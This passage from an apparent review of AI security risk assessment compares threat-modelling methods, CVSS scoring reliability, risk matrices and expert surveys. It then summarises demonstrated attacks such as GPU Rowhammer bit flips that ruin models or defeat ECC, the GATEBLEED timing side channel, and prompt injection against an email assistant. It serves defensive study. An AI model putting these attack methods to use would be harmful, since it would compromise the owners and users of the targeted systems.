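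The entry also does not distinguish a bit flip that barely affects the model from one that ruins it. The analysis correctly shows that the hardware flaw can affect the model's answers, but an experiment is needed to measure how often it does.

### What happens when a new attack appears

*Top-down* analysis starts from one attack and one product. ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI, helps by describing the steps an attacker takes, from reconnaissance to the final impact. For each step, the analyst looks for a vulnerability in the product that would permit it. If the product permits every step, the attack is possible. This method keeps the analysis focused on what attackers might actually do, but the analyst has to start again for each new attack.

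The asset-centric method avoids much of that repetition because the footprint does not depend on any particular attack. When researchers publish a new attack, the analyst adds its requirements to the table and compares them with the existing footprint. If a company's AI system runs through five separate environments, from data collection to deployment, working top-down would mean examining twenty attacks in each environment, or a hundred combinations. Starting from assets, the company would survey five environments and break down twenty attacks. A twenty-first attack would add one breakdown instead of five more examinations, and the company could reuse an existing breakdown if there was one, since an attack's requirements are the same for every product.

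The same assumptions about outside components can also apply to several products. If a game and a medical records system use the same pre-trained model, the same doubts about how its maker trained it apply to both. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues let a team assume less danger if the model has a documented history, a reputable maker, or many users and researchers who have examined it. Popularity is weak evidence against a backdoor, though, because a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret trigger will look sound to everyone who doesn't have the trigger.

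A footprint can be reused only while it remains accurate. A new data source or tool changes it, and an attack might rely on something that fits none of the eight types. The Intel researchers recommend combining the two approaches, since a top-down study of a particular attack can reveal what the list of assets omits.

The researchers tried the method on two systems. One answers questions from a company's documents. They found strong protection around the stored documents but concluded that cleverly worded prompts might get past the filter in front of the model. The other is an agent that writes and compiles Rust programs. They traced how it could install an attacker's package in place of an internal one of the same name, through a path that crosses the code, the build tools and the package registry. Both results are plausible, but they are predictions that the paper does not compare with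 real attacks or with a second team's analysis. In both cases, much of the analysis also uses plain words like "read", "write" and "execute" instead of the nine capabilities. The researchers have built a program to do the comparison automatically, but the table of attacks it needs is unfinished.

### How the classes are drawn

Analysts need more than a list of assets to identify vulnerability classes. Alhajjar and colleagues at RAND followed a generative AI system's architecture from the training data and tokenisation (cutting text into small units), through the model's layers, to the user interfaces, and asked what weakness could arise at each point. This produced their 31 classes, which they define by structural weakness rather than by attack technique.

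The analysts conclude that training data present the greatest overall risk of any component, because poisoned or unverified data can plant a weakness while the developer is building the model, and that weakness stays in the model wherever it is deployed. A malicious email, by contrast, affects the assistant that reads it. The analysts also consider the parts that accept text during use, such as the prompt and the document retrieval system, to be major points of exposure. They advise owners to concentrate controls on these parts and on the training data.

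That ranking applies to generative AI in general, and a particular owner may have good reason to depart from it. For example, a company that rents a finished model cannot inspect its training data, however risky that data is, but it can choose which documents the model reads.

The same structural reasoning supports the finding that many of these classes are only partly patchable, since no single line of code contains what a model has learned from its data. The RAND researchers compare these classes to architectural weaknesses in traditional computers. They advise treating such weaknesses as ongoing risks, restricting what the system may do and monitoring it, though these measures may reduce the vulnerability without removing it. This judgement is hard to reach from a demonstration, which would show that an attack works today but not that next year's model will probably share the weakness.

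*STRIDE-AI* (2026) instead uses five layers, each representing a class of assets. It puts direct prompt injection in the user interface layer and indirect prompt injection in the application layer, where plugins bring in outside text. This split is sensible if different engineers are responsible for the two layers, but it separates vulnerabilities that have the same cause.

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives its classes from published research. The researchers read 85 papers, labelled the main attack mechanism in each, and merged the labels until they had 13 stable types, which they assigned to four layers of an agent's architecture. Each type has at least some research behind it, which guards against invented threats. But the list cannot include a weakness that nobody has published on, even though an analyst examining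 the architecture directly might find it.

A total of 13 or 31 is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous AI systems are, because it depends on where the analysts drew the boundaries between classes. A manager who counted the serious classes in each component could make any component look worse by dividing its weaknesses into more classes.

### From a software bug to a wrong answer

Class-level analysis also has to connect ordinary software and hardware flaws to the model's behaviour. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a paper that organises existing research), Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) attempted this for *compound AI systems*, which combine several models with databases, tools and other software. They searched CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, for flaws in the frameworks, packages and libraries these systems use. They then sorted the flaws by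 whether they compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, and marked those that let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges.

The analyst next connects each type of damage to an asset, tracing a familiar software flaw to an effect that a user of the AI system would notice. A library that reads past the end of its allotted memory can leak weights, users' queries or stored documents, depending on what lies there. Tampering with the weights can make the model misclassify things or spread false information. Blocking updates to the database of recent knowledge leaves the model unchanged, but its answers go out of date.

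Banerjee and colleagues also grade attackers by access. The weakest can only reach the system remotely, as customers of an online service do. Others have privileged control of its software, can observe or interfere with the hardware by running their own programs (often by renting space on the same cloud machine), or can physically handle the device. A flaw that requires physical access may matter much less in a guarded data centre than in a lamp-post camera that a thief can take home.

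They mainly argue that flaws at different layers can combine so that an attacker needs less access than studying any single layer would suggest. In their example, a prompt injection triggers a bug in a software library, the bug makes the machine access memory next to the model's weights often enough to cause Rowhammer bit flips, and the model starts to give wrong answers. Rowhammer normally requires the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine, but here the attacker would only have to send text.

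An analyst who considered each class alone would miss this chain, so the example is a good argument for looking across layers. It is much weaker evidence of danger, because all the links have to hold in the same system: the injection must reach a suitable bug, the bug must produce the right pattern of memory access fast enough, the weights must be in the vulnerable rows, and the flips must land on bits that matter. If each link independently had an even chance of holding, the whole chain would work about 6 per cent of the time, but the diagram doesn't show the actual chances. Analysis can find such combinations with little effort, so it can also produce far more of them than any team could investigate.

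### Asking experts what attackers can do

The methods so far assess what an attacker could achieve with a certain kind of access. RAND (2024) instead studied which attackers could get the access needed to steal an advanced model's weights. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff at leading AI companies and experts on insider threats. It identified 38 *attack vectors*, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories, with examples ranging from guessing passwords to bribing employees and taking over the building by military force.

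A vector needed some support to make the list. Usually this was evidence that someone had carried it out against a real digital system. Failing that, the researchers accepted it if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several testified to cases that were not public. They then defined five categories of attacker:

- amateurs
- professionals making opportunistic attempts
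- criminal syndicates and insiders
- leading state-backed groups on standard operations
- the most capable states on their top-priority operations

They estimated the feasibility of all 190 combinations of vector and attacker on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Experts gave initial estimates, saw the provisional scores, suggested corrections, and then discussed them in workshops.

The score is the rough likelihood that one operation by the most capable member of the category would succeed against an average technology company with only commonplace security. An operation succeeds if it gets the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief still needs other attacks to obtain them. The likelihood accounts for whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, so it includes a judgement about motive, which the asset-centric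 method leaves out. When it announced the study, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, where an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of success and a top state more than 80 per cent.

These definitions make the scores comparable but limit where a reader can apply them. An attack is less likely to succeed against a company with better security than the imagined victim. Because each score covers a single operation, a company that attracts many attackers faces higher odds that at least one will succeed. The scores also describe feasibility at the time of the study, and RAND warned that some could change substantially.

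Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. An expert's silence about a score might therefore mean either agreement or lack of knowledge. Because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, the final figure is a judgement of where opinion centred, not a calculated average.

The experts disagreed little about ordinary digital attacks such as stolen credentials. They disagreed widely about physical intrusion, supply chains, human agents and side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing or stray radio emissions. They agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Most agreed that the uncertainty was large for attacks specific to AI. The estimates are therefore least settled for the attackers and techniques that a company would find hardest to investigate itself.

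The researchers disregarded expert opinions that conflicted with recorded attacks, so nobody could score a method as infeasible for criminals if criminals had repeatedly used it. Herley's asymmetry applies here, because records can disprove the claim that attackers can't do something but not the claim that they can. Evidence could therefore raise a score far more easily than lower it. The study nevertheless lists several reasons why its assessments might be too low. States keep their best methods secret, many advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and a state that has already developed a tool can reuse it for much less than the original cost.

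For each of the five kinds of attacker, the study describes a level of security intended to stop them. A measure against an attack vector generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector, so a one-point difference could decide whether a company would need the measure. Two years later, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) developed one level, aimed at organised crime and insiders, into 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors, a broader programme than a demonstration of one theft could have produced. These vectors are ways of stealing weights and are unrelated to the 31 vulnerability classes that Alhajjar and colleagues found.

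The 2024 study covers only theft. It leaves out data poisoning, attacks that corrupt a model, and prompt injections that do not lead to code execution. It therefore does not assess how bit flips damage a model's accuracy, and a low score for a hardware attack would not show that the hardware is safe from bit flips.

### Twenty classes in sixty-five days

The company with the email assistant had planned to spend about three days on each of its twenty vulnerability classes. With the asset-centric method, it could instead spend the first 25 days on the footprint and then two days on each class.

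The footprint would show early on that anyone who can email a customer can contribute to the model's inputs. The outputs include instructions to the mail program, so prompt injection could affect what leaves the company, and the team can rank it near the top of the list before anyone has written a malicious message. Another customer of the cloud provider might be able to influence the weights through bit flips, but only if the provider lets strangers share a GPU. The team can now compare the two classes by how many people could attempt them, since prompt injection is open to anyone in the world and bit flips to a few tenants at most.

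Suppose the product manager then proposes to fine-tune the model on customers' stored email. The team would change one entry to show that strangers could now contribute to a training dataset as well as to the inputs. Because strangers can already put a trigger in a later message, backdoor attacks would come into scope. The team would learn this while the proposal is still on paper and very easy to change.

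This analysis does not measure how well the team's defences work. The comparison treats each requirement as either met or not met, so a mail filter that stops 95 per cent of malicious messages is hard to represent. If the team leaves "contribute" in the footprint, the filter seems to make no difference, and if it removes the entry, the analysis omits the 5 per cent of messages that get through. The team can record the filter as a constraint, but it needs a test to get the 95 per cent figure.

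The more serious mistake in a footprint is to wrongly rule out an attacker's access. If the team records that strangers cannot share its GPUs when they can, it excludes bit flips and every other attack that depends on that access, and no later step will bring them back. The opposite mistake only leads to some unnecessary protection. The team should therefore first check the entries that rule out access, and ask the cloud provider to confirm how it allocates the GPUs.

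## How accurate and consistent qualitative judgments are

The quality of an analysis like the company's footprint depends on the judgement of the people who fill it in. Researchers have tested such judgement on conventional software by giving many people the same system or flaw and comparing their answers with one another and with an answer key. Much of the evidence on how well analysts do comes from these experiments, so applying it to AI is an inference. Analysts may well do worse on AI systems because they have had less practice with them, but the experiments did not measure that.

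### What analysts miss

In Microsoft's STRIDE method, an analyst diagrams how data flow through a system and then checks its parts against a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In 2013, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen reported what they described as the first measurements of how well the method works, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. Their 57 participants were final-year master's students in computer science.

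In the first two years of the study, 41 of the students worked in ten teams on a system for producing and selling digital newspapers. The teams spent about 25 hours each on average. Two of the researchers then marked the reports independently and calculated two ratios:

> precision = correct threats / (correct + incorrect threats)
>
> recall = correct threats / (correct + overlooked threats)

The average student team listed 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Precision (the share of listed threats that were correct) averaged 0.81, and recall (the share of applicable threats that were listed) averaged 0.36. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that had login and access controls. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall was 0.31.

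Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats and another found 8 of 60, although both had attended the same lectures and used the same method. The more successful team also listed 15 incorrect threats, the most of any team. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more correct threats. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that found it harder to identify threats tended to identify more of them.

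"Correct" has a narrow meaning here, because nobody attacked the system. The markers counted a threat as correct if it matched an entry in STRIDE's catalogue, applied under the stated assumptions and seemed realistic to them. They could not count a threat as overlooked if the catalogue lacked it, so recall measures only how thoroughly the teams worked through the catalogue. Professionals might do better than students, though Scandariato and colleagues cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training in threat modelling, less than these students received.

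Gaps in the list are a particular worry for AI. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods designed for AI to a real system rather like the email assistant. This system reads customers' emails and attachments and uses language models to help write market reports. They compared the results with a list of ten risks to language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Of the nine risks that applied to the system, two methods identified four each. The third method, which is based on STRIDE, identified three and missed prompt injection, the first item on OWASP's list.

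All three methods missed the same five risks: supply-chain flaws, careless handling of the model's output, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs), leaks of the operator's instructions, and misinformation. Excessive agency is a serious omission for an email assistant that may act on injected instructions. However, the result comes from a single system, and the researchers decided which threats matched which OWASP risks, leaving an entry blank when the match was unclear. They also applied the methods themselves, so the result is better evidence about the methods than about the people who would normally use them.

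Language models can do some of this work, but not yet dependably. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) reports a test of eight models, in 52 configurations, on sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and the improvement was too small to make their threat modelling reliable. Models adapted to telecommunications or security did not consistently beat general ones. The rule for choosing each next word also had a significant effect, so a setting unrelated to security could change the analysis.

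Testing the accuracy of an analyst, human or machine, requires a set of correct answers. *Auspex* (2025) describes a language-model tool developed at JPMorgan Chase. Its developers tested it on eight real banking systems that the bank's experts had already analysed, but the developers could not treat those analyses as correct answers because the experts' practices were not standardised. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* describes using applications deliberately built with known vulnerabilities instead. Researchers can then count the vulnerabilities an analyst misses without relying on another analyst's opinion, but only those that the applications' makers thought to include.

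### Scoring the same flaw

Even when analysts know about a flaw, they may disagree about how severe it is. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each vulnerability from 0 to 10. To calculate the base score, an analyst answers eight questions. Five ask where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether a user must take part, and whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The other three ask how much confidentiality, integrity and availability are lost. A formula converts the answers into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated critical.

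*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 196 CVSS users each scored four flaws from a set of eight. One was a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a doctored PDF file triggers. About 60 per cent of participants called the attack local, which matches the official guidance, and 40 per cent said it came over the network. Participants had even more trouble with *scope*, the CVSS term for whether harm spreads. For each of the five flaws compared, about 60 per cent said it does not spread and 40 per cent said it does. On a measure where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, all five scored below 0.1.

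A single answer can change the severity level. A flaw in how Google Chrome handles certain images has an official score of 8.8 (high), but changing only the answer on scope raises it to 9.6 (critical). Scope may be even harder to judge for prompt injection, because analysts could disagree on whether the vulnerable component is the model or the whole application around it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of them changed at least one severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 per cent) differed from the original.

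These figures probably overstate the usual inconsistency. Wunder and colleagues chose questions and flaws because experts had found them troublesome. Half of the repeated ratings concerned missing safeguards that do no damage by themselves, and some participants did not consider these to be vulnerabilities at all. The participants also worked from short descriptions, while analysts at work usually know more about the system. But the flaws included the top three types on MITRE's 2022 list of dangerous software weaknesses, so they were not obscure. In an earlier study that Wunder and colleagues summarise, Holm and Afridi had 384 people use an older version of CVSS to score flaws chosen mostly at random. The severity levels these people assigned differed from those in the US government's vulnerability database in 38 per cent of cases.

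Participants in Wunder's study who had used CVSS for longer were not more accurate, although an earlier experiment by Allodi and colleagues had found that experience helped. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but 30 per cent of the sample had never read them. One participant described answering that an attacker needed physical access to a device just to force a low score, so the formula added nothing to the judgement the participant had already made.

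### Scores that barely separate attacks on AI

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether established schemes can rank attacks on language models. They used CVSS and three other schemes to score 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). For the numerical schemes, they measured how widely the scores varied relative to their average. For the others, they measured how evenly the attacks were spread across the possible answers.

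The scores varied very little. Questions with a fixed set of answers, such as those in CVSS, distinguished between the attacks especially poorly, and more general questions did better. A team that ranked twenty vulnerability classes this way might get nearly equal scores for many of them.

However, three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) first rated each attack. The researchers then averaged the ratings, rounded the result and reviewed the models' reasoning. Averaging and rounding can hide differences. For example, an attack rated 1, 3 and 5 gets the same score as one rated 3, 3 and 3. The low variation may therefore come from the schemes, the models or the averaging, and finding out which would require a panel of human scorers. Low variation is also a fault only if the attacks differ in severity. That is plausible for attacks as different as a jailbreak and the theft of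 a model, but it needs separate evidence.

The researchers checked the models on nine ordinary software flaws that people had already scored. The models gave the same CVSS answers as people for seven of the nine. Under a second scheme, SSVC, which covers among other things whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, they matched all four answers for only one flaw, though 27 of the 36 individual answers agreed. Mansour Bahar and Wazan regard this as close agreement and attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original scoring. The check was easier than scoring the 56 attacks, which had no published scores, because the models may have seen the nine flaws' public scores in training.

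### How a coarse grid misranks two risks

Many teams combine their ratings of likelihood and harm in a grid called a *risk matrix*. *STRIDE-AI* includes one for AI systems, in which scores above 20 count as critical and help the team choose what to fix. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher, even when every estimate that goes into it is correct.

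Suppose the company with the email assistant measures likelihood and harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls any value of 0.5 or more "high". *Expected harm* is likelihood multiplied by harm.

| Risk | Likelihood | Harm | Rating on the grid | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | High on both scales | 0.26 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.99 | High on harm only | 0.49 |

A manager who follows the grid will deal with A first, although B's expected harm is nearly twice as large. The grid puts harms of 0.51 and 0.99 in the same category but likelihoods of 0.49 and 0.51 in different ones. If a second analyst put B's likelihood at 0.51, B would move to the top category, so small disagreements near a boundary can reorder the list.

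A finer grid makes such errors smaller but does not remove them. With five equal levels on each scale, a team might multiply the level numbers to get a score. A risk with likelihood and harm both at 0.41 falls in level 3 on each scale and scores 9. A risk with likelihood 0.39 and harm 0.59 falls in levels 2 and 3 and scores 6. The order is again wrong, because the first risk has an expected harm of 0.17 and the second 0.23.

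Cox found that grids do worst when the likelier risks are the less harmful ones, and that following them can then be worse than choosing at random. Some AI vulnerabilities may follow this pattern. Prompt injection against a chatbot that can only talk may be likely but do little harm, while theft of a valuable model's weights may be less likely but far more harmful. A team that could estimate a likelihood of 0.49 could multiply likelihood by severity instead of using the grid. Teams usually have only a rough range, and if that range crosses a boundary between boxes, recording the range is more honest than picking a box.

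### What pooled opinion adds

Asking more people can reduce the effect of individual errors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 broad risks using the Delphi method, which resembles the way RAND collected its ratings. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, saw what others had written and could revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The rounds also remove disagreements caused only by misread definitions, and the written reasons help readers understand the disagreements that remain.

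The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures specific to AI. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4).

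That interval describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the uncertainty about the true chance of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues state that the figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. They also note that experts may have pictured different routes to the threshold. Two experts who both answer 20 per cent may therefore be thinking of different events, such as a financial loss and a million deaths.

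Averaging removes errors only to the extent that they are independent. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* experts has an error with a standard deviation of

> σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If experts' errors were uncorrelated, averaging the judgments of 272 experts would reduce the error to about 6 per cent of σ, the standard deviation of a single expert's error. With a correlation of 0.3, it would reduce the error only to 55 per cent of σ, while averaging just four experts would reduce it to 69 per cent. Nobody knows the real correlation, but experts who read the same papers and follow the same incidents are likely to share some mistakes.

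### Structure, several raters and recorded assumptions

Defenders of qualitative analysis can reply that a well-run team would avoid many of these errors by following a structured method, using several raters and writing down its assumptions. There is some encouraging evidence for this, but not much.

In the third year of their study, Scandariato and colleagues compared the security requirements that students wrote before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four teams neglected user authentication, although the task explicitly included it. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, secure channels for sending them and time limits on sessions. But the students had also spent longer with the system by then, and there was no comparison group.

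The kind of structure also affects which threats analysts find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who used the "risk-first" technique found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. Those who used the "risk-last" technique found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. A company with three months to assess twenty vulnerability classes would probably prefer the risk-first technique, since finding the worst threats matters most.

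Using several raters should help most when they are listing threats. In the two categories where the students overlooked the most threats, the researchers saw no particular threat that the teams kept missing. The teams were therefore missing different threats, and merging their lists would have filled some of the gaps. If each team independently found 36 per cent of the threats, two teams together would find 59 per cent and three would find 74 per cent, though the merged list would also include every team's false alarms. Many companies already use more than one person for scoring, and Wunder's participants reported that an average of ten people take part in an evaluation. Companies' final scores may therefore be more consistent than those of individuals working alone, but they would not be more accurate if the most senior person usually settles disagreements.

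Written assumptions help readers tell a mistake from a difference in premises. One team of students assumed that the newspaper system had unlimited storage, which ruled out some denial-of-service threats. Another assumed that it shared storage with other systems, which added threats of information disclosure. Because both teams stated their assumptions, the markers could judge each list of threats against them. Analysts usually leave such assumptions implicit, according to *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021). Written descriptions also help people who check an analysis later. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, by Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, reports an experiment with 98 participants. As Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues summarise it, the experiment found that descriptions of the system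 and its threats are sometimes more useful for this checking than diagrams.

Two raters can also help a team estimate how many threats both have missed, if they work separately before comparing notes. Suppose one of the company's analysts lists 12 ways for an outsider to misuse the assistant and another lists 10, with 6 on both lists. The second analyst found half of what the first found, so she probably found about half of all the threats, which would put the total at about 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. This estimate will be too low if both analysts overlook the same kinds of threat, as the three AI methods did when they missed the same five risks. The company would therefore gain more from a second analyst with a different background and checklist than from one who works the same way as the first.

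## What individual demonstrated attacks have shown

A second analyst may find threats the first missed, but neither can measure an attack's damage, and both may trust a defence that nobody has tried to break. Researchers who build attacks can measure the damage and test the defences, at least on the system they attack. GPUHammer (2025) ruined image classifiers by flipping bits in a graphics card's memory. GATEBLEED (2025) revealed facts about a model's training data through the timing of an Intel processor. Cascade (2026) combined software and hardware flaws with an attack on a language model, but calculated the overall result instead of running the whole chain.

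### One flipped bit in a graphics card

Before 2025, researchers knew from simulations that a flipped bit could severely degrade a model. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which one flip in the top exponent bit of a weight cut accuracy by up to 99 per cent, and almost half of all weights were vulnerable. But nobody had caused such a flip on a separate graphics card. To flip a bit with Rowhammer, an attacker must access a row of memory thousands of times before the hardware next refreshes the neighbouring rows. A GPU takes about four times as long as an ordinary processor to fetch data from memory, and it refreshes that memory more often, so an analyst could reasonably have concluded that the attack would be too slow.

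The researchers assumed that the attacker and the victim took turns using one GPU, as customers of some cloud services do. They also assumed that the attacker could run ordinary programs without special privileges, and that the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that hardware can repair a flipped bit, was off. They tested three NVIDIA GPUs, spending 30 hours on each of four banks (sections of memory) per GPU. They caused eight bit flips on the RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with at least one in each bank tested. They caused none on a laptop RTX 3080 or on the A100, a server GPU with a different type of memory.

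They then used four of the eight flips against five image classifiers that stored their weights as 16-bit numbers. Two flips hit the top exponent bit and two hit the fraction. The table shows the share of test images each model classified correctly after one flip of each kind.

| Model | No flip | Flip in top exponent bit | Flip in fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
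| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The test images come from a thousand categories, so random guessing would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time. The exponent flip therefore left the models no better than guessing, while the fraction flip had almost no effect.

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour. In each attempt, the researchers moved the model in memory so that the flip hit a different weight. With one of the exponent flips, the models had lost on average 20 per cent of their accuracy after two attempts and more than 99 per cent after eight. The attack did little to models with 32-bit weights because none of the flips landed on the top exponent bit, though the researchers expected that a longer search would find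 one that did. The attack relied on a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, which let the researchers place the victim's weights where a bit could be flipped. They left attacks on NVIDIA's standard allocator, which waits longer to reuse memory, for later work.

Lin and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA in January 2025, and the company confirmed it. In an advisory of 9 July, which Nussbacher (2025) forwarded to a mailing list in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, the company recommended that customers protect themselves with ECC. The Hacker News (2025) quoted the company's caution that the risk depends on the memory device, platform, design and settings. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists seven product families covered by the advice, although the researchers had flipped bits on only one card. Lin and colleagues had found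 that ECC slowed machine-learning tasks by 3 to 10 per cent and took up about 6.5 per cent of the memory, but they had not tried to defeat it.

### From damaged models to a broken defence

A flipped weight harms only the model that contains it, but three other attacks targeted a GPU's page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program can reach. An attacker who corrupts an entry can gain access to other programs' data. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes one of these attacks, GeForge, which gave the attacker a command prompt with full control of the computer. It caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000. GeForge and a similar attack, GDDRHammer, worked with the computer's IOMMU switched off. This hardware unit limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

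In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over a computer with its IOMMU on. They also copied cryptographic keys and a language model's weights from an A6000. They cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80 per cent to zero by altering a single branch in a shared mathematics library, without changing the weights. They still needed ECC to be off, but they found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default. NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice, and Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty.

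ECC on these cards can correct one flipped bit in a group of 16 bytes and detect two. Three flips can register as one, in which case the hardware "corrects" the wrong bit and continues running. Earlier attacks caused too few flips for two or three to fall in the same group. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) concentrated the hammering on the rows next to the target. On the same model of card, it caused about 150 times as many flips per gigabyte as the most productive earlier attack, and about 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer.

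| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | Conditions for the most serious result | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | ECC off | Ruined classifiers |
| GeForge | 18 | ECC and IOMMU off | Control of the computer |
| GPUBreach | 45 | ECC off, IOMMU on | Control of the computer |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | ECC and IOMMU off | Control of the computer |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | ECC and IOMMU on | Control of the computer |

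In four memory banks of an A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it silently miscorrected. Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The researchers could cause about one such error an hour, so if recovery takes 18 minutes, the card is unusable nearly 23 per cent of the time.

The researchers also took control of the host computer. The silent error allowed this even with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough to take control if the IOMMU was off. ECC is therefore not sufficient protection for this card, in Herley's sense of "sufficient". ECC still makes the attack much slower. A takeover took 1.1 minutes with ECC off, but with ECC on the researchers first needed about four days to find suitable bits.

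They could test ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied their other three cards offered no way to enable it. They found no flips on the newer cards they tried or on cards with other types of memory. NVIDIA learned of the attack in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the company issued a notice on 21 August advising customers to use ECC and the IOMMU together, monitor memory errors and restrict untrusted programs.

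### GATEBLEED and the timing of a processor

Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones, so an attacker who sees a model's confidence scores can guess whether it trained on a particular record. Operators can respond by hiding the scores. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could get the same information from the hardware.

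One attack exploits AMX, a unit in recent Intel server processors that multiplies matrices. To save power, the processor shuts the unit down in stages when it is idle. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 after a long idle period. A program on the same processor core can time its own multiplication to infer whether an AI model has just used the unit.

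Response time can reveal private information when the amount of work a model does depends on that information. An *early-exit* model stops partway through its layers once its prediction is confident enough, so it tends to stop sooner on examples it was trained on. Researchers built a 24-layer model that could stop after the twelfth layer. From timing alone, they correctly identified 78 per cent of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the others, for an overall accuracy of 81 per cent.

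The attack's usefulness depends on how many of the records the attacker checks were in the training data. If 100 out of 10,000 were, the attack would, at the measured rates, flag 78 of those 100 and 1,584 of the other 9,900, so fewer than 5 per cent of the flagged records would be correctly flagged. If half the records were in the training data, about 83 per cent would be.

The researchers also attacked a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each piece of text to one or more of several sub-networks called experts. Their model had two experts, one with 24 layers and the other with fewer. The attack always identified the chosen expert when the two differed by eight or more layers. Its accuracy fell to 90 per cent at a difference of five layers, 69 per cent at three and 46 per cent at two, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Many mixture-of-experts models use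 experts of equal size, so this version of the attack may reveal little about them.

The attacker had to run a program on the same core as the model and be able to start the model. The demonstrations used small models. The mixture-of-experts model was trained on 784 English sentences, and another model classified handwritten digits. The researchers also searched the code of popular AI libraries and found more than a dozen places where a private value decides whether the processor uses AMX, then built working attacks modelled on some of them. The other cases rest on analysis of the vulnerability class, and the demonstrations make them more credible but do not confirm each one.

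Intel confirmed the findings after a disclosure process from May 2023 to May 2024. In June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update that mitigates the most serious variants. As a general defence, the researchers favour powering the unit off whenever the processor switches between programs, which they estimate would raise power use by 2 to 12 per cent. Even after retraining, three existing attack detectors scored 10 per cent or less on GATEBLEED, compared with 63 to 100 per cent on five older techniques.

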